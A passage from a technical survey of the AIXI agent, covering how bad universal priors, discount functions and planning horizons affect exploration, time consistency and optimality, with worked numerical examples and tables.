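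The agent departs from π only if the value it expects from π becomes very low. If the left lever stopped giving reward, the value of π under ξ would fall, and at some point the agent would deviate on the small chance that hell does not exist. A smaller ε delays that point. Leike and Hutter show that a suitable ε brings AIXI's value, measured from the start, arbitrarily close to that of π in every environment. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, AIXI only needs to copy π for the first 44 steps, because the later steps carry less than 1% of the discount weight. There are finitely many histories of that length, so some ε is below the value of π on all of them.

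This rules out guarantees even for simple tasks. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and let π be a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns 1/3 on average, while random guessing earns 1/2. (If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices, and AIXI succeeds at this task.) In a Markov decision process, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop that gives some reward.

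Leike later rebuilt the prior so that the mixture ξ need not belong to the model class. Each environment gets a modified copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior moves a fraction 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its copy. With ε = 0.1, the copies hold nine tenths of the weight, and this share stays the same as long as the agent follows π.

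### Whether training could remove the bias

An operator could override the agent for a while and force it to try other actions. One forced deviation may be enough to undo the effect of the prior above. The hell environment always gives a reward of 0 after a deviation, so a single positive reward rules it out and leaves the agent with the original mixture ξ.

But a different dogmatic prior would survive the training. Suppose the operator plans 10,000 steps of training, and ν behaves exactly like ξ for those steps whatever the agent does, punishing deviations from π only afterwards. The forced actions then provide no evidence against ν, and the agent adopts π as soon as the operator stops. Training for 20,000 steps would overcome this prior, but not one whose punishments start after step 20,000. So training can remove a particular bias, and probably most biases that arise by accident, but no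 fixed amount of it works for every universal prior. Forced exploration is also risky, because some environments do contain traps.

### Two further bad priors

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior removes the agent's preferences altogether. It requires a finite lifetime m, meaning that all discount weights after step m are zero. Suppose there are two actions, left and right. The prior uses a new machine whose programs each begin with m extra bits, one for each step of the agent's life. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one. The rest of the program runs on an ordinary machine, which receives the resulting actions.

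For a lifetime of three steps there are eight possible strings of extra bits, all with the same weight. Whichever three actions the agent takes, the eight strings turn them into each of the eight possible action sequences exactly once. The percepts therefore have the same probabilities whatever the agent does. The agent also cannot learn the swaps from experience, because a percept carries no information about the bits for later steps. All policies therefore have the same value, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

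The construction needs a finite lifetime because m bits can scramble only m actions. If the lifetime also included step m + 1, the agent's action at that step would matter again.

Leike adds a prior that disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Each program proposes actions and estimates the reward they will bring, and AIXItl uses only programs that it can prove never overestimate this reward. Leike's prior is defined by a machine that, while running any program, also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the machine finds one, it outputs an estimate that is too high. If the axioms are consistent, it never finds one and behaves exactly like an ordinary machine. But a proof that a program never overestimates its reward would now also prove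 the axioms consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. If AIXItl looks for its proofs in Peano arithmetic, it therefore finds no program it can use and takes no action. A better proof system would not help, because the same construction works against any system that cannot prove its own consistency.

### How few bits the bias takes

Leike and Hutter measure how far their machines are from an ordinary universal machine U by the length of the compilers between them.

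| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine's programs on U | Extra bits to run U's programs on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |

These are upper bounds. For the dogmatic prior, the last column gives 4 bits when ε = 0.1 and 20 bits when ε = 0.000001. By the invariance theorem, a predictor that switched from U to the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 would risk only about 4 more errors over its lifetime, but the same switch can stop an agent from ever exploring. The compiler in the other direction is also short if π is a simple policy, such as "always pull the left lever".

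The indifference prior has a larger effect on program length. It adds m bits to every program, where m is the agent's lifetime in steps, so an agent that lives for a million steps needs a million-bit compiler.

### The search for a natural machine

The usual reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural and suggest that the examples could guide the search for a natural one, but "natural" is hard to define.

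*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes calling a machine natural if it has a short compiler on a reference machine that everyone accepts. That would exclude Müller's machine, whose compiler must contain a million random bits. But Leike and Hutter object that the proposal only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The table also suggests that only a very strict limit on compiler length would exclude a dogmatic machine for a simple policy, since such a machine has short compilers in both directions.

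Müller tried to define the weights without choosing a reference machine, on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. In his example, an unnatural machine needs one extra bit to behave like an ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs a million bits to behave like the unnatural one. He therefore considered a random walk among universal machines. At each step, a coin toss supplies the next input bit, and the walk moves to the machine that the current one becomes after reading it. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the walk spent a stable long-run share of its time at each machine, these shares could serve as weights, and unnatural machines would get little weight.

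Müller proved that no such stable shares exist, because there is a sequence of universal machines in which each turns into the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1. Once the walk enters this sequence, it has a positive chance of never coming back. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus, since each emulates many slightly altered copies of itself.

Some restricted sets of machines have stable shares, but nothing singles out one set as the right one. If a set works, so does the set obtained by relabelling all the output strings in a computable way, and the two give different probabilities. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity, because a theory of strings cannot determine which string stands for which object. The theorem rules out only one method, and the wider conclusion rests on analogy, though no one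 seems to have found a method that avoids the ambiguity.

Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that the mixtures of these machines' priors, with any computably approximable weights, are exactly the ordinary universal priors. Averaging therefore rules out none of these priors, and someone still has to choose the weights. The proof is about prediction, but it only rearranges weights, so it should also hold for environments that respond to actions.

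Genewein and colleagues maintain that the universal prior is mathematically motivated from first principles and not arbitrary. That is a good defence of giving simpler environments more weight, but which environments count as simple depends on the choice of universal machine. On a dogmatic machine, the hell environment is one of the simplest. A more modest position follows the practice in algorithmic information theory and keeps only results that hold for every universal machine. These include on-policy value convergence and Orseau's negative result, but generally not claims that AIXI does well at a given task.

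### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

Two results had seemed to show that AIXI is optimal in a strong sense. The first uses a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score a policy by its average value over all environments, with the prior weights:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν, start), summed over all ν in M.

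This sum is the value of π under the mixture ξ. AIXI maximises that value, so it has the highest possible score as long as the measure uses AIXI's own prior.

An AIXI agent built on one universal prior can score close to the minimum when scored under another. Let a be AIXI's first action, and consider an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with a, and 1 forever if it starts with any other action. A second prior assigns this environment a weight of 0.999 and divides the remaining 0.001 among all environments in proportion to their original weights. This prior is also universal, but under it the same AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

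Leike and Hutter also keep the measure fixed and change the agent. An agent that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score. A computable policy can come arbitrarily close to that score by storing the minimiser's first moves in a table, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow the table. AIXI is then nearly as unintelligent as the original measure allows. Similarly, for any computable policy, including "do nothing", and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which the policy scores within ε of the maximum.

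*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that this sensitivity may be a strength, because there are many kinds of intelligence and different machines could measure them. It also allows negative rewards and proposes using only machines that give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores exactly 0, halfway between the best and worst possible scores, because its results in each environment and the mirror image cancel out. Many machines satisfy this condition, however, and the scores still depend on the choice of machine.

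The second result was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

In a small class, Pareto optimality does exclude some policies. In the rich, barren and coin environments with γ = 0.9, always pulling the right lever has values of 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. Trying the right lever once and switching to the left for good after a reward of 0 has values of 1, 0.45 and 0.5. The second policy is never worse and is better in the barren environment, so the first is not Pareto optimal.

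We can now add an environment that gives a reward of 0 at the first step. At the second step it gives 1 for the right lever and 0 for the left, and it repeats that reward forever. In this environment, always pulling the right lever has a value of 0.9 and the more careful policy has a value of 0, so the more careful policy no longer dominates.

The general proof does this for every rival policy. If a rival does better than π in some environment, there must be a history after which the two choose differently and the rival does better. The proof uses a second environment that replays this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program stores only one history and one action. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not dominate π. Leike extends the proof to policies that choose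 at random. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality cannot distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action.

### A simplicity bias in the maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested the effect of the prior in the maze described earlier. They compared a Bayes-optimal agent with a uniform prior to an agent based on minimum description length (MDL). The MDL agent acts optimally for the simplest environment that the data have not ruled out, and moves on to the next simplest when the data rule that one out.

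Both agents used the location class, and in this test the dispenser paid at every step. The MDL agent earned significantly more.

Program length played no part in this result, so it is not evidence for preferring simple hypotheses in that sense. The programs for the possible environments were identical apart from the dispenser's position, so their lengths gave no useful ranking. Aslanides and colleagues ranked them by position instead, reading the grid row by row from the top left corner, where the agent starts. The "simplest" hypotheses were the ones that placed the dispenser in the top rows, and the MDL agent checked those first. The uniform prior put most of its weight further away, so the Bayesian agent often went deeper into the maze before it had finished with the tiles nearby. If the tiles had been numbered from the bottom right corner, the same MDL rule would have sent the agent to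 the far end of the maze first.

The planner, rather than the prior, may explain some of the gap. The Bayesian agent did worse with a dispenser that always gave a reward than with one that did so three times out of four, although the first is easier to identify. Aslanides and colleagues attribute this to the planner, which looked only 6 steps ahead. When one visit without a reward rules out a tile, the agent soon has few possible locations left, and they may all be too far away for the planner to find.

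### Wrong priors in ordinary problems

Dogmatic priors are worst cases. Researchers have also measured how much a wrong prior worsens performance in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several levers, or arms, and its choices have no lasting effects. The usual measure is regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with always pulling the best arm.

Most of this work concerns Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights and takes the best action for that hypothesis. In the two-lever example with the pessimistic weights, the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the right lever. A Thompson sampler draws the rich environment with probability 0.03 at each step, so it first tries the right lever after about 33 steps on average.

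Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, calculated how the regret depends on the prior weight p of the true hypothesis, for two arms and two hypotheses. Over T steps, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to

- √(T/p) if p is small;
- √((1 − p)T) if p is close to 1.

The upper bounds assume that no single reward shifts the odds between the hypotheses by more than a fixed factor. Dividing p by 100 multiplies the worst-case regret by 10. To show that a small p can increase regret this much, Liu and Li use an example much like the two levers. The second arm gives a reward with probability 1/2 under both hypotheses, so pulling it gives no information. The first arm's probability is slightly higher than 1/2 under one hypothesis and slightly lower under the other, about 0.535 and 0.465 for p = 0.01 and 10,000 steps.

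For any fixed p, the regret per step still tends to 0. The proof uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the expected value of 1/w stays constant over time, where w is the current weight of the true hypothesis. The chance that w ever drops to a tenth of its starting value is therefore at most 1 in 10. This bound also holds for a Bayes-optimal agent, but such an agent may keep w constant by never testing the true hypothesis, whereas a Thompson sampler continues to test it at a rate that depends on w.

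The guarantee weakens if p is tiny. With p = 1/T, √(T/p) equals T, so the agent may lose a fixed amount at every step. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) warns that the standard bounds assume diffuse priors, which make the agent explore every arm enough. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports more robust behaviour in games where the players' actions change a shared state. Regret per step kept falling with Gaussian, t-distributed, exponential and beta priors, and the less regular priors only made the early results more variable. But this experiment varied only the shape of the prior, which is a milder test than giving the best action almost no chance.

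Many real problems are too short for long-run guarantees to matter. A news site may have only a few chances to recommend an article before a new reader leaves. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, consider tasks of H steps that come from a true prior, while the agent uses a different one. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the average rewards of the arms differ by at most B, the wrong prior costs a Thompson sampler at most

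2 × H² × δ × B

in expected total reward. One factor of H appears because the chance that the two versions of the agent have diverged grows with every step, and the other because a divergence can affect the rewards of the whole task. With δ = 0.01, rewards between 0 and 1 and 10 steps, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With 50 steps the bound is 50 out of 50, which says nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the dependence on H² is unavoidable in the worst case, when there are many more arms than steps.

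Their bound also covers partially observable problems, but only for algorithms whose action probabilities change gradually with the posterior. The Bayes-optimal agent doesn't qualify, because near the threshold for experimenting, a tiny change in the weights switches it from one lever to the other. Its average loss is still small. The value of a fixed policy under a prior is an average over environments, so if values lie between 0 and 1, replacing the prior with one at distance δ changes that value by at most δ. The policy that is best under the wrong prior is therefore at most 2δ worse than the best policy under the right one.

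This bound is consistent with the results about dogmatic priors. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 can be at a distance of up to 0.909 from the original, and at that distance the bound is 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it excludes nothing. The bound also applies only to the average over environments drawn from the true prior, so the loss in a rare environment can be much larger. Simchowitz and colleagues remark that over very long horizons the prior only needs to give the truth a tiny weight, since Bayesian algorithms should then converge to the best policy. That is reasonable for Thompson sampling in bandits, but the Bayes-optimal agent stuck on the left lever is a counterexample to the general claim.

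An agent that faces many related tasks can learn the prior from the earlier ones. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated tasks of 10 steps with six arms, whose average rewards were correlated within two groups of three. A Thompson sampler with a standard prior did worse than samplers that had estimated the prior from previous tasks. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, a sampler that learned both the averages and the correlations earned almost as much reward as one given the correct prior. A sampler that learned only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward.

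Experience from earlier tasks can also mislead. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) tests a non-Bayesian algorithm that starts with 500 old samples from each arm. The first arm now pays 0.6 on average and the second 0.5. The algorithm allows for a rise of up to 0.05 in the first arm's average since the old data were collected. If the old average was 0.49, its upper estimate for the first arm is 0.54, which is too low but still higher than the second arm's average. It soon settles on the first arm, with less regret than a similar algorithm that has no old data. If the old average was 0.40, the upper estimate is only 0.45, so the algorithm pulls the second arm almost every time and its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. The damage is much smaller if the old data come from an algorithm that chose arms to earn reward, because it would rarely have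 pulled an arm that paid badly at the time and so would have left few misleading samples.

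## The discount function

The prior weights determine how likely the agent thinks it is that an untried action is better than its usual one. The discount function affects how much reward the agent will give up to find out. It also determines how far ahead it is worth planning and whether the agent will keep to its plans.

### The effective horizon

The discount weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on form a discount sequence. Of the weight Γₜ that is unspent at step t, the fraction Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ remains after k more steps. The effective horizon is the number of steps this fraction takes to fall to some small ε:

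Hₜ(ε) = the smallest k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so what happens beyond the effective horizon changes a policy's value by at most ε. If ε = 0.01, two policies that behave identically up to the horizon have values within 0.01 of each other.

With geometric discounting, Γₜ is γᵗ/(1 − γ), so the fraction left after k steps is γᵏ, whatever the agent's age t. For γ = 0.99, this fraction falls to 0.01 after ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2 steps, so the effective horizon is 459 steps at both step 1 and step 1,000,000.

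The quadratic sequence γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)) instead gives the agent a horizon that grows in proportion to its age. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so all terms but 1/t cancel in the sum from step t onwards, leaving Γₜ = 1/t. The fraction of this sum left after k steps is t/(t + k), which reaches 0.01 when k = 99t. The horizon is therefore 99 steps at step 1 and 99,000 at step 1,000.

The table compares these two sequences with three others that Leike discusses. The last two columns use ε = 0.01.

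| Discounting | Weight γₖ | Unspent weight Γₜ | Effective horizon Hₜ(ε) | At step 100 | At step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime (m = 20,000) | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (1 − ε)(m − t + 1) | 19,702 | 9,901 |
| Geometric (γ = 0.99) | γᵏ | γᵗ/(1 − γ) | ln ε / ln γ | 459 | 459 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√k)/√k | about 2e^(−√t) | about 2√t · ln(1/ε) + (ln ε)² | about 113 | about 942 |
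| Power (β = 3) | k^(−β) | about t^(1−β)/(β − 1) | about (ε^(−1/(β−1)) − 1) · t | about 900 | about 90,000 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/t | (1/ε − 1) · t | 9,900 | 990,000 |

In the subgeometric case, the unspent fraction is e^(√t − √(t+k)), so √(t + k) has to exceed √t by ln(1/ε). Squaring both sides gives the formula. (Leike's table omits the factor 2.)

A finite lifetime makes the agent more short-sighted as it ages, and its designer has to know the lifetime in advance. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give two natural justifications for geometric discounting: it suits an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step, and it matches a constant rate of interest. But geometric discounting has a fixed time scale, and Hutter (2006) objects in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that for every horizon some task needs a longer one. For example,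 a horizon of five steps is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

Hutter therefore recommends quadratic discounting, which needs no preset time scale. Half of the agent's remaining weight always falls within the next k steps, where k is its age in steps, and Hutter remarks that people aged k years also seldom plan for more than about the next k years. Other sequences decay more slowly, such as γₖ = 1/(k ln² k), which places half of the remaining weight beyond roughly the next k² steps.

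A growing horizon has drawbacks too. At step 1, the quadratic agent puts half of its weight on the next reward, so it is impatient when it has the most to learn. Some proofs also no longer apply. Kim and Lee extend the guarantees for their agent from geometric discounting only to sequences in which each weight eventually stays below a fixed fraction of the one before, which keeps the effective horizon bounded. The extension does not cover the quadratic sequence because the ratio of its successive weights tends to 1.

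### Discounting by date and by delay

The agent replans at every step, so it may not carry out its earlier plans. It is time-consistent if its later choices always agree with those plans. This depends on whether it discounts a reward by its date or by its delay from the present.

The formula for value discounts by date, so the reward at step 50 has weight γ₅₀ whether the agent is at step 1 or step 49. Dividing by Γₜ rescales all the weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An agent that discounts by delay instead gives the reward at step 50 a weight that depends on how many steps away it is, so the weight changes as the reward approaches.

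Lattimore and Hutter cover both cases by letting the weights depend on the agent's age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives at step k to the reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

If the condition holds, the later weights are the first ones rescaled, so the best plan stays the same. If it fails, the ratio of the weights for some pair of dates changes over time. One can then offer the agent a choice between a reward at the earlier date and a reward at the later one, with the amounts set so that it prefers one at step 1 and the other at step k.

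Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe human choices, fails the condition. It gives a reward at a delay of n steps the weight 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means more impatience. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day. With κ = 0.2 per day, the numbers come out as follows:

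| Days until the $100 | Discounted worth of the $100 | Discounted worth of the $110 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.29 | 15.28 |
| 5 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 91.67 |

The agent plans to wait for the $110, becomes indifferent when five days are left, and then prefers the $100. A geometric agent compares $100 with γ × $110 every day, so its preference never changes.

An agent with quadratic discounting can choose differently between a smaller reward now and a larger one later as it ages, yet it never revises a plan. At step 1, a reward one step later counts for a third as much as an immediate one, so the agent takes $100 now over $110 at the next step. At step 30, the ratio is 30/32, which makes the $110 worth about $103, so the agent waits. It already gave steps 30 and 31 the same relative weights at step 1, so it planned then to wait at step 30.

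Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent kind that depends on delay alone. Time consistency requires the ratio of the weights for two dates to stay the same as the dates approach, so the ratio of the weights at delays of 31 and 30 days must equal the ratio at delays of 1 and 0 days. Every extra day therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor.

*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) explains what each requirement means for algorithms. Let D(s, t) be the factor by which an agent at time s discounts a reward at time t. Consistency means that D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) for every time u between s and t. Quadratic discounting has this property, but hyperbolic discounting does not. With κ = 0.2, for example, two successive 5-day delays give a hyperbolic discount factor of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, while a single 10-day delay gives 1/3.

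Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this property when they calculate the value of a situation from the value of the next one, a step known as the Bellman equation. For a discount sequence of the usual kind, the equation is

value at t = (1/Γₜ) × the expectation of (γₜrₜ + Γₜ₊₁ × value at t + 1).

The equation holds for any discounting by date, but unless the discounting is geometric, the best action can depend on the date as well as the situation. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to bring hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning overlooked this dependence on the date, and that a method whose policy took time into account learned faster and received more reward. If the discounting depends only on delay and is not geometric, the equation fails, because the agent at t + 1 weighs the future differently from the agent at t.

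### What an inconsistent agent can do

The simplest option for a time-inconsistent agent is to ignore the problem and follow whichever plan looks best at each step. The agent may also benefit from restricting its later choices in advance. Lattimore and Hutter analyse a third option, in which the agent treats itself at each later step as a separate player in a game, with its own discount weights, and reasons backwards from what those players will do.

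In their example, the agent at step 1 gives the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it will give the rewards at steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1. At step 1 it can either take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, which it values at 8, or take a reward of 1 and choose again at step 2.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Worth at step 1 | Worth of the remainder at step 2 |
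|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that ignores its inconsistency passes up the 4 because it plans to get the 9. At step 2 it changes its mind and takes the 3, so its rewards are worth only 5 by its original weights. An agent that reasons backwards foresees this and takes the 4. It would give up as much as 1 unit of discounted reward to bind itself to the plan worth 9.

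Reasoning backwards leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which here means a policy that the agent cannot improve on, at any step, by deviating at that step alone. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists whenever rewards in the distant future contribute almost nothing to value. But there may be several. In one of their examples, one equilibrium gives a reward of 1/2 at the first step and another gives 2/3 at the second. The agent also has to know in advance how its discounting will change. Lattimore and Hutter consider these difficulties a further reason to choose consistent discounting.

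An agent that foresees its own inconsistency can still be worse off because of it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts a result from economics about quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which combines geometric discounting with an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. Even people who know they discount this way save less than they would with geometric discounting.

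Small inconsistencies in the discount weights do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, measured by the agent's original weights, in terms of how much the weights change from one step to the next. If the weights shift by a total of 0.0001 at each step and only the first 100 steps matter, the agent loses at most about 0.02 in discounted reward. Rounding errors in a geometric sequence are therefore not a concern. But a large inconsistency can lead an agent to put off a reward forever, as can happen when it always looks a fixed number of steps ahead.

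### Three kinds of discounting in one experiment

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in a small simulation. The agent, AIμ, knows the true environment μ and only has to plan, so its behaviour could not be due to its prior or to a lack of exploration.

The environment was a Markov decision process with two actions. The first gave a reward of 4 and sent the agent back to the start. The second moved the agent one place round a ring and gave a reward of 1,000 on every sixth consecutive move, and nothing otherwise. Over a 200-step run, always taking the first action earned 792, and always taking the second earned 33,000.

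The agent planned with a Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. At each step, Lamont and colleagues recorded the agent's plan and checked whether its next action matched the plan.

| Discounting | Setting | What the agent did | Total reward | Departures from the previous plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ up to 0.4 | Took the 4 every time | 792 | 0 |
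| Geometric | γ from 0.6 | Went round the ring | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ below 1.8 | Went round the ring | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | Took the 4, always planning to start on the ring at the next step | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic | κ above 1.8 | Took the 4 every time | 792 | 0 |
| Power | β = 1.01 | Took the 4 for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, then went round the ring | 15,412 | 0 |

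(The text of the paper gives the two hyperbolic ranges the other way round, presumably by mistake, since a larger κ makes the agent more impatient.)

With κ = 1.8 the agent procrastinated forever. At every step, it planned to collect one more 4 and then set off round the ring. The geometric and power agents never departed from their plans, as expected from the theory, except that at γ = 0.5 the geometric agent switched erratically between the two courses. Lamont and colleagues suspect that the search was too inaccurate to identify the better one.

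The planner seems to have affected other cases too. The large reward comes on the sixth move, so with γ = 0.5 the first trip round the ring is worth 0.5⁵ × 1,000 = 31.25, while taking the reward of 4 forever is worth 8. With γ = 0.4 the values are 10.24 and 6.67. An exact planner would go round the ring when γ is about 0.37 or higher, but the simulated agent did so reliably only when γ was at least 0.6.

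Exact planning would also have prevented the procrastination at κ = 1.8. Setting off at once is worth 1,000/(1 + 5 × 1.8) = 100, while collecting one more reward of 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 6 × 1.8) = 88.7, so the recorded plan was not the best one. An exact planner can also procrastinate, but in this environment it should do so only when κ exceeds about 8. With κ = 10, setting off at once is worth 19.6 and delaying by one step is worth 20.4, so an exact planner would wait at every step for the same reason.

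Lamont and colleagues' explanation that the power agent changed course because its horizon grew is doubtful. With β = 1.01 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is already about 10²⁰⁰ steps at the start. At step 1, the large reward has a discounted value of about 164, compared with about 10 for seven rewards of 4, so an agent that planned exactly would have gone round the ring from the beginning.

The search settings are a more likely explanation. For geometric and hyperbolic discounting, the search looked 10 steps ahead and drew 10,000 samples, with an exploration constant of 0.01, which scales the bonus for rarely sampled actions. For power discounting, Lamont and colleagues had to lower the constant to 0.001 and raise the number of samples to 100,000, and they cut the search to 7 steps, the fewest that revealed the large reward. Power weights shrink roughly as 1/t, and the estimated rewards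 shrink with them, but the exploration bonus does not. As the agent ages, the bonus therefore grows relative to the estimated rewards, so the search samples more widely and is more likely to discover the way round the ring.

### Discounted value and average reward

An agent that maximises long-run average reward can put off acting forever, even though this may seem a more natural goal than discounted value for an agent meant to do well over an unlimited life. In an example from Hutter, the agent receives a reward of (k − 1)/k if it first takes a certain action at step k, and no other reward. An agent with a lifetime of m steps waits until step m, so as m grows without limit, it never acts and receives nothing. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.99, it acts at step 10 or 11, which give exactly the same discounted reward.

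Hutter also asks when the two measures agree on a given sequence of rewards. One is the average reward over steps 1 to m as m grows. The other is the discounted value of the rewards from step k onwards as k grows. Either may settle down to a limit or keep fluctuating, as three reward sequences show:

| Rewards | Average reward | Geometric value (γ = 0.9) | Quadratic value | Value with weights 1/(k ln² k) |
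|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | tends to 1/2 | alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 | tends to 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
| One 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, … | tends to 1/2 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | tends to 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
| One 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | tends to 1/2 |

With geometric discounting, the agent's horizon eventually covers only part of a single run of equal rewards, so the agent's value depends on which run it is in. The horizon under quadratic discounting grows in proportion to the agent's age. It eventually covers many runs in the second sequence, but only a few in the third, where the runs lengthen just as fast.

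Hutter's theorems make this precise for discount weights that never increase over time. He measures the horizon by the ratio Γₖ/γₖ, which is the constant 1/(1 − γ) for geometric discounting.

- If Γₖ/γₖ grows at least in proportion to k and the average reward has a limit, the discounted value has the same limit.
- If Γₖ/γₖ grows at most in proportion to k and the discounted value has a limit, the average reward has the same limit.
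- If both limits exist, they are equal, however the horizon grows.

Power discounting, including quadratic discounting, meets both growth conditions, so for these sequences one limit exists exactly when the other does. The requirement that weights never increase is necessary. If the odd steps have weight 0 and all the rewards fall on odd steps, the discounted value is always 0, even though the average reward may be 1/2.

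### What a discovery is worth

A discovery that takes n steps can improve only the rewards after those n steps, so its benefit cannot exceed the fraction of the discount weight that remains.

Suppose an agent receives 1/2 at every step if it stays where it is. Fifty steps away there may be a dispenser that gives 1 at every step, and the agent assigns this possibility a probability of p. The walk earns nothing, and if there is no dispenser the agent has to walk 50 steps back. With geometric discounting, going to look has the value

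p × γ⁵⁰ + (1 − p) × γ¹⁰⁰ × 1/2.

With γ = 0.99 this equals 0.605p + 0.183(1 − p), which exceeds 1/2 only if p is above 0.75. With γ = 0.999 it equals 0.951p + 0.452(1 − p), which exceeds 1/2 if p is above about 0.096. At p = 0.2, the agent with γ = 0.999 sets out immediately and the agent with γ = 0.99 never does.

An agent may not take a longer walk even when it is certain of finding a dispenser. With γ = 0.99, half of the discount weight falls in the first 69 steps, so the agent would not walk 70 steps to a known dispenser. With γ = 0.999, it would walk at most 692 steps.

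A geometric agent either sets out immediately or never does, because the comparison is the same at every age. A quadratic agent may do better to wait, because the steps it loses on the walk take up a smaller share of its remaining weight as it gets older. With p = 0.2, until step 411, setting out at once is worth less than staying forever. After that it is worth more, but waiting longer is better still until about step 864. The agent plans from the start to leave at about that step, and it keeps to the plan because its discounting is consistent.

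Raising γ makes an agent with geometric discounting explore on weaker evidence, but some evidence is always too weak to make it explore. Hutter notes that in bandit problems, the Bayes-optimal policy can still get stuck on a worse arm however close γ is to 1. A horizon that grows without limit removes this obstacle in bandits and other environments where no mistake is permanent. Over all computable environments, however, such a horizon can make even weak asymptotic optimality impossible.

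## The planning horizon

The discount function determines how much a distant reward counts, but an agent that runs on a computer can consider only the rewards its search reaches.

### Lifetime, moving window and search depth

In writing on AIXI, "horizon" can mean several things besides the effective horizon. It can mean a fixed lifetime of m steps, where the agent adds up its rewards until step m. It can also mean a moving window of h steps, where the agent adds up only the next h rewards at each step. The search depth, or planning horizon, is the number of steps ahead at which a planning program stops to limit computation. The agent may value rewards beyond that point, but it never calculates them.

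A moving window can make an agent postpone a reward forever. In Hutter's example, the agent receives a single reward, which is (k − 1)/k if it first acts at step k. At step 10, an agent with a window of two steps compares acting at once, for 9/10, with acting at step 11, for 10/11, so it waits. At step 11 it compares 10/11 with 11/12 and waits again. Because the later reward is always larger, it never acts.

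| What the agent maximises | When it acts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
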